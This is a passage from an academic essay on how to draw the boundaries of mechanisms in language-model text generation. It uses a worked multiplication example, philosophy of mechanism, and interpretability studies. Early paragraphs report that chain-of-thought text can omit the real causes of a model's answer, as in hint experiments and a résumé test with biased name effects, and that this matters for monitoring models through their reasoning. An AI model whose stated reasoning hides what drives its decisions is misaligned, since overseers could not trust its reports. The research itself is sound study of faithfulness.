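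They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each of eight résumés. Models in this kind of test almost never mention ethnicity or gender, but Qwen3-8B wrote certain sentences more or less often about a Black woman's résumé than about a White man's. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The estimate comes from a regression rather than resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the hint experiment.

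Dura and colleagues report that Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a chain of thought can be faithful to the computation even if it omits some causes, and find that many chains fail the hint test but pass other tests of faithfulness. This dispute matters less for deciding how many mechanisms there are than for monitoring a model by reading its reasoning, because the line "347 × 80 = 27,760" can supply the number for the final sum whether or not the network multiplied in the way the line suggests.

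### Turning points and stages

Bogdan and Macar, in a post also called *Thought Anchors*, call sentences the intermediate states of a reasoning trace. High importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sentence to be a stage of the trace. The calculation of 27,760 has a distinct role, but it may have almost no importance as measured by resampling. "Wait" can have a large effect on the answer by redirecting the reasoning, without doing any of the work that follows.

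Groups of sentences are better candidates for working parts. In the binary-digit problem, Bogdan and colleagues divide the solution into chunks: the model sets up a conversion to decimal in sentences 13 to 19, carries it out in sentences 20 to 33, and works out the number of binary digits in sentences 34 to 41. It then finds a conflict with its earlier answer of 20 and checks its work. Blocking attention to sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, had a particularly strong effect on sentence 46, where the model decides to check that value, and sentence 59, where it confirms it. The chunks have distinct functions, and later ones use what earlier ones produced.

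The evidence comes from one solution, and the researchers drew the boundaries themselves with the help of the attention patterns. They call the links between sentences a "tentative" circuit. Another language model assigned labels such as "plan generation" based on the text alone, without access to the network's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* provides some support from inside the network, because simple classifiers could predict from a model's activations which sentences would prove important under resampling. But this is again evidence about importance, and a network could represent a sentence as a turning point without organising its work into stages.

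Text can also affect the answer without forming stages. The hint in the multiple-choice questions acted through many small choices spread across the chain of thought, and no single sentence or chunk accounted for its effect. Explaining that answer requires the text as a whole, but perhaps doesn't require dividing it into parts. The multiplication is easier to divide because we can change each product separately and predict how the sum should change.

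## Where to draw the boundary for a given question

The two products and the sum may be stages in arriving at 29,842, but someone could ask a different question about the same fourteen passes. A pluralist about boundaries would say this is why several ways of counting have looked reasonable. On this view, the phenomenon we want to explain determines the boundary of its mechanism, so one episode can be fourteen runs of one mechanism and a single run of another.

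Nobody seems to have defended pluralism for text generation, but it follows fairly directly from what philosophers of biology say about mechanisms. Some writers on neural networks also come close to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to specify precisely what they want to explain, and to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) hold that our interests partly determine which elements of an AI system we need to know about.

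### What the phenomenon settles

In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser finds problems with other ways of deciding what belongs to a mechanism, such as using natural boundaries like cell membranes. The mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane, and much of what lies inside the membrane has nothing to do with contraction. The edge of a neural network has the same problems. The sampler is outside the network but can change the answer, and many features inside the network are irrelevant to any given multiplication.

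Simon's criterion, the strength of interactions, also has problems. Kaiser points out that someone has to choose how strong an interaction must be to count, and that background conditions can interact strongly with a mechanism without being part of it. So we couldn't determine where one run ends from even an exact comparison of what tokens and the cache carry alone.

That leaves relevance to the phenomenon, which philosophers disagree about how to define. Kaiser argues that a realist can accept that scientists choose their phenomena and still say that the mechanism for a sufficiently specified phenomenon has a real boundary. Bechtel holds instead that scientists impose the boundaries. Kaiser objects that there would then be no fact about which parts belong to which mechanism. For the multiplication, the dispute makes little practical difference, because both sides would begin by asking what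 we want to explain.

The answer has to name an object as well as what it does. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, define a phenomenon as an object engaged in some event, process or state, such as a muscle fibre contracting. The network gives 29,842 a high probability, but the network and sampler together write it, so these are two phenomena.

Kaiser and Krickel also distinguish explaining a result from explaining a process. For example, we can ask why a cell contains a certain protein, or what happens at each step as the cell makes it. The causes of a result come before it, whereas the components of a process occur during it.

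This removes part of the disagreement between those who see separate runs and those who see stages. Someone asking why the text contains 29,842 can treat the earlier passes as prior causes and describe them as a series of runs, while someone asking how the model multiplies counts the same passes as parts of the process. The two can agree on every fact about what the network did.

Under the rule about timing, how we classify a computation can depend on whether the software uses a key-value cache. If the fifth pass uses stored activations, the computation that produced them happened earlier and counts as a prior cause, but if the software recomputes them during the fifth pass, the same computation counts as a component. We can avoid this dependence by taking the phenomenon to be the model's whole progress from the start of the text to the distribution.

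### Quarter-neurons

The most serious objection to pluralism is about how we divide a system into parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principled way to tell good divisions from bad ones. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when other neurotransmitters reach it. Textbooks explain this in terms of receptors, channels and ions. She imagines an alternative explanation that divides the neuron into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Neurotransmitters change the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the last, which releases neurotransmitters of its own.

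This account is true and describes real causes, but it is a poor explanation of how neurons work. Even so, the quarters pass the mutual manipulability test, because changing a quarter can change what the neuron does, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes what each quarter does.

We can divide an episode just as badly. Suppose we divide the multiplication into passes 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–14. The second block produces "27,760; 347 ×", which is the first product plus the start of the next line. If changing the product changes the answer, and changing the prompt changes the product, this block passes the test just as the product alone does.

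A pluralist can reply that we choose the phenomenon but not what is causally relevant to it. If we ask why the model answered 29,842 rather than 29,752, then either replacing the first product, 27,760, with 27,670 changes the answer to 29,752 or it doesn't. If it does, an account that leaves out that product is incomplete, whatever our interests are.

This is a good reply about the outer boundary, but Franklin-Hall is mainly concerned with divisions inside it. The three stages and the four blocks include the same causes, so we can't use causal relevance to decide which division is better. She considers a requirement that the properties of a part that matter to the behaviour be at least as stable as the behaviour, but quarter-neurons meet it too. Requiring the most stable parts possible would lead down to basic physics, and accepting whichever parts scientists use would describe their practice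 without explaining it.

The stages do have some advantages over the blocks. If the model adds a few words to its working, passes 5 to 8 will contain something else, but there will still be a first product. A critic could answer this point by defining the second block by its content, as "the first product and the start of the next line". The better argument for the stages is that they let us say which piece of arithmetic went wrong, though this is a practical reason to prefer them, not the general principle Franklin-Hall asks for.

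Interpretability researchers face the same problem inside the network. Many find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations using a few active features from a large set. According to Hu and colleagues, these features aren't a unique way to divide up the activity. Individual features may differ between separately trained autoencoders even when the subspaces they occupy, roughly the directions they cover together, stay much the same. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what remains constant across conditions and implementations. This should help exclude artefacts of one method, but it wouldn't exclude arbitrary divisions that anyone could reproduce by measuring, such as quarter-neurons.

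The pluralist's reply also leaves open how much difference something must make to count as part of the mechanism. Changing a semicolon to a full stop might lower the probability of 29,842 from 0.900 to 0.899. The size of this change is a fact about the model, but we have to choose the threshold above which the semicolon counts as part of the mechanism.

### A procedure for finding the boundary

The pluralist's reply suggests a practical way to find the outer boundary:

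1. Name the phenomenon, including the object involved, where the process starts and ends, and which other outcome we are comparing it with.
2. Propose a boundary, starting with the narrowest plausible one, and list what crosses it.
3. Hold fixed whatever crosses it, as long as we take that thing for granted in asking the question.
4. Change things outside the boundary and check whether the outcome still changes.
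5. If it does, widen the boundary to include whatever made the difference, and repeat.

Without the condition in the third step, almost any boundary would qualify. The thirteenth pass depends only on the weights, the newest token and the cache. If we hold all of these fixed, nothing earlier can affect its distribution, and the procedure would stop there whatever the question. But someone who asks how the model got from the prompt to 29,842 takes only the prompt and the weights for granted. The products must therefore be free to vary, and if varying them changes the answer, the boundary is too narrow.

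The comparison in the first step limits what belongs inside the boundary. Cutting the computer's power would prevent any answer, but the power supply doesn't explain why the model wrote 29,842 rather than 29,752. Different training could have produced the other number, but we treat the weights as given unless we are asking how the model came to multiply this way.

The fourth step can make something that normally matters seem unimportant if the model has a backup for it. It can also make something seem necessary when changing it only disrupts other parts. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, whereas birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden change had disturbed other circuits that the region feeds into. This is another reason to avoid crude changes to a language model.

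### Four questions about generated text

Suppose we ask why the model favoured a first product ending in 0 rather than 2. We hold the weights and the text up to that point fixed and start with the fifth pass. With the text fixed, it doesn't matter how the sampler picked the earlier tokens, and later passes can't affect the digit because they haven't happened yet. But changing the activations stored from earlier positions could change the digit even if the text stays the same, so the boundary has to include the computation at those positions.

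The mechanism may also leave out much of the fifth pass. If our model has separate circuits for a product's last digit and its rough size, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for sums, the circuit for size is irrelevant to the final 0. The mechanism would then span several positions but use only part of the network at each one.

To explain the final 29,842, we take only the weights and the prompt as given and start with the thirteenth pass. We can test whether the answer depends on the first product by changing that product. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which replaced the result of a random substep of a multiplication with another random number. It reports a "decent success rate" in changing the final answer as expected. If our model behaves the same way, the boundary has to include the passes that compute the products and the sampler's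 choices between them. It can leave out the fourteenth pass, which comes after the answer, and probably the semicolons. The result is a single run with three stages, slightly shorter than the episode.

When a model is stuck repeating a twelve-token phrase, we might ask why it writes the phrase again instead of moving on. For this question, we take the copies already in the text as given, and the original prompt probably matters little once there are several. A different choice at any of the twelve tokens could break the loop, so the boundary has to include all twelve passes and the sampler, and a run is one round of the phrase. If we ask why the loop began, we also have to explain the copies, so the boundary has to include the text that led to them.

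Suppose a faulty calculator supplies the first product as 27,670 and the system answers 29,752. If we ask why the answer is wrong, the calculator belongs inside the boundary with the model and the sampler, because repairing it would correct the answer. If we ask why the model didn't detect the mistake, we take the calculator's output as given and leave the calculator outside.

It is less clear whether the calculator can be part of a mechanism for something the *model* does. Kaiser and Krickel suggest that most components of a mechanism have to be inside the object whose behaviour we are explaining, but they disagree about the exceptions. Krickel, unlike Kaiser, thinks that every component must be inside the object at some point. The calculator is never inside the model, so on Krickel's view we would have to explain the behaviour of the model and calculator together. This seems sensible anyway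 when the calculator does the hardest part of the arithmetic.

The table shows what we should expect from a model that works as described, not the results of experiments on a particular model.

| Question | Taken for granted | Outside change that still matters | Boundary after widening | How to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the first product end in 0 rather than 2? | Weights and text so far | Different activations at earlier positions | The relevant circuits at all positions so far | One run from text to distribution |
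| Why did the model answer 29,842 rather than 29,752? | Weights and prompt | A different product | The working and the answer, with the sampler | One run with three stages |
| Why does the phrase keep repeating? | Weights and copies so far | A different sampling rule | One round of the phrase, with the sampler | One run per round |
| Why did the system with the calculator answer 29,752? | Weights and prompt | A repaired calculator | The model, sampler and calculator | One run that extends outside the model |

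### A boundary that is too narrow

Researchers can choose a boundary that suits their method but not their question. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) asked whether a written chain of thought reflects how a model solves a problem. They gave school mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The prompt contained either three worked examples followed by the problem or the problem alone.

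They used sparse autoencoders to find features in an early layer at the final token. They then copied some of the feature values from the worked-examples condition into the other one and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer}).$$

In the larger model, the correct answer usually became more probable. In one setting, copying just two features raised its log-probability by more than 3.2, a roughly 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. The smaller model showed no reliable benefit. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

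Their question is about a process spanning many tokens, but their experiment changes activations at only one, the final token. They acknowledge that it "does not trace causal effects through the reasoning process", and attribute this to the method, which takes a snapshot of the activations. The final token also seems to have been the end of the prompt, in which case the model hadn't yet written any reasoning about the problem. The copied features may therefore reflect what the model picked up from the worked examples, such as the expected form of an answer. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two conditions, as might be expected if the examples had a broad effect on the model.

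The experiment provides evidence only about how worked examples affect the model's predictions from the end of the prompt. To learn whether the model uses its written steps, the researchers would have to let it write them, change one, and trace the effects to the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest such stepwise interventions as future work.

### A boundary that is too wide

The procedure only widens a boundary, so it can't correct one that is too wide from the start. This mistake is easy to miss, because a description of the whole episode can be true without showing which step failed. "The model split 86, found two products and added them" fits an episode that ends in the correct answer, 29,842, and also one that ends in 29,752, which is 90 too low. In the second episode, the model may have written 27,670 instead of 27,760 as the first product, written 27,760 correctly but used 27,670 in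 the sum, or used the right numbers and added them wrongly.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* sorts multiplication mistakes into four kinds along similar lines. In an addition error, the model fails to add up the partial results. In a copy error, it copies those results incorrectly into the addition step. In a reconstruction error, a partial result conflicts with the digit-by-digit working behind it. In a shortcut error, the model has learned a shortcut for certain multiplications, usually ones involving 0 or 1. Anyone trying to improve the model would need to know which kind of mistake it makes.

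Success rates for whole episodes don't show which step a model gets wrong. Suppose the task is to add two products, and a model gets each product right 90% of the time and always adds correctly. If its mistakes are independent and never cancel out, it will get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers right. A second model that always gets the products right but adds correctly only 81% of the time would have the same score, but only the second model would benefit from more practice at addition.

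Franklin-Hall reports that mechanists don't think merely stating which inputs lead to which outputs explains a system, because it treats the system as a black box. Kästner and Crook make a similar point about CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. We could find out that the label caused the mistake without learning why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of things and to written words. Kästner and Crook want explanations of whole systems, but by that they mean accounts of how the parts work together.

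An account of the multiplication can likewise cover the whole episode as long as it describes what happens at each stage. Sometimes the text is enough to find the mistake, as when the first product is written as 27,670. If the text contains 27,760 and 2,082 but the answer is 29,752, the text doesn't show whether the model used the wrong number or added the right ones incorrectly. To find out, we would have to examine what the network computed in the thirteenth pass.
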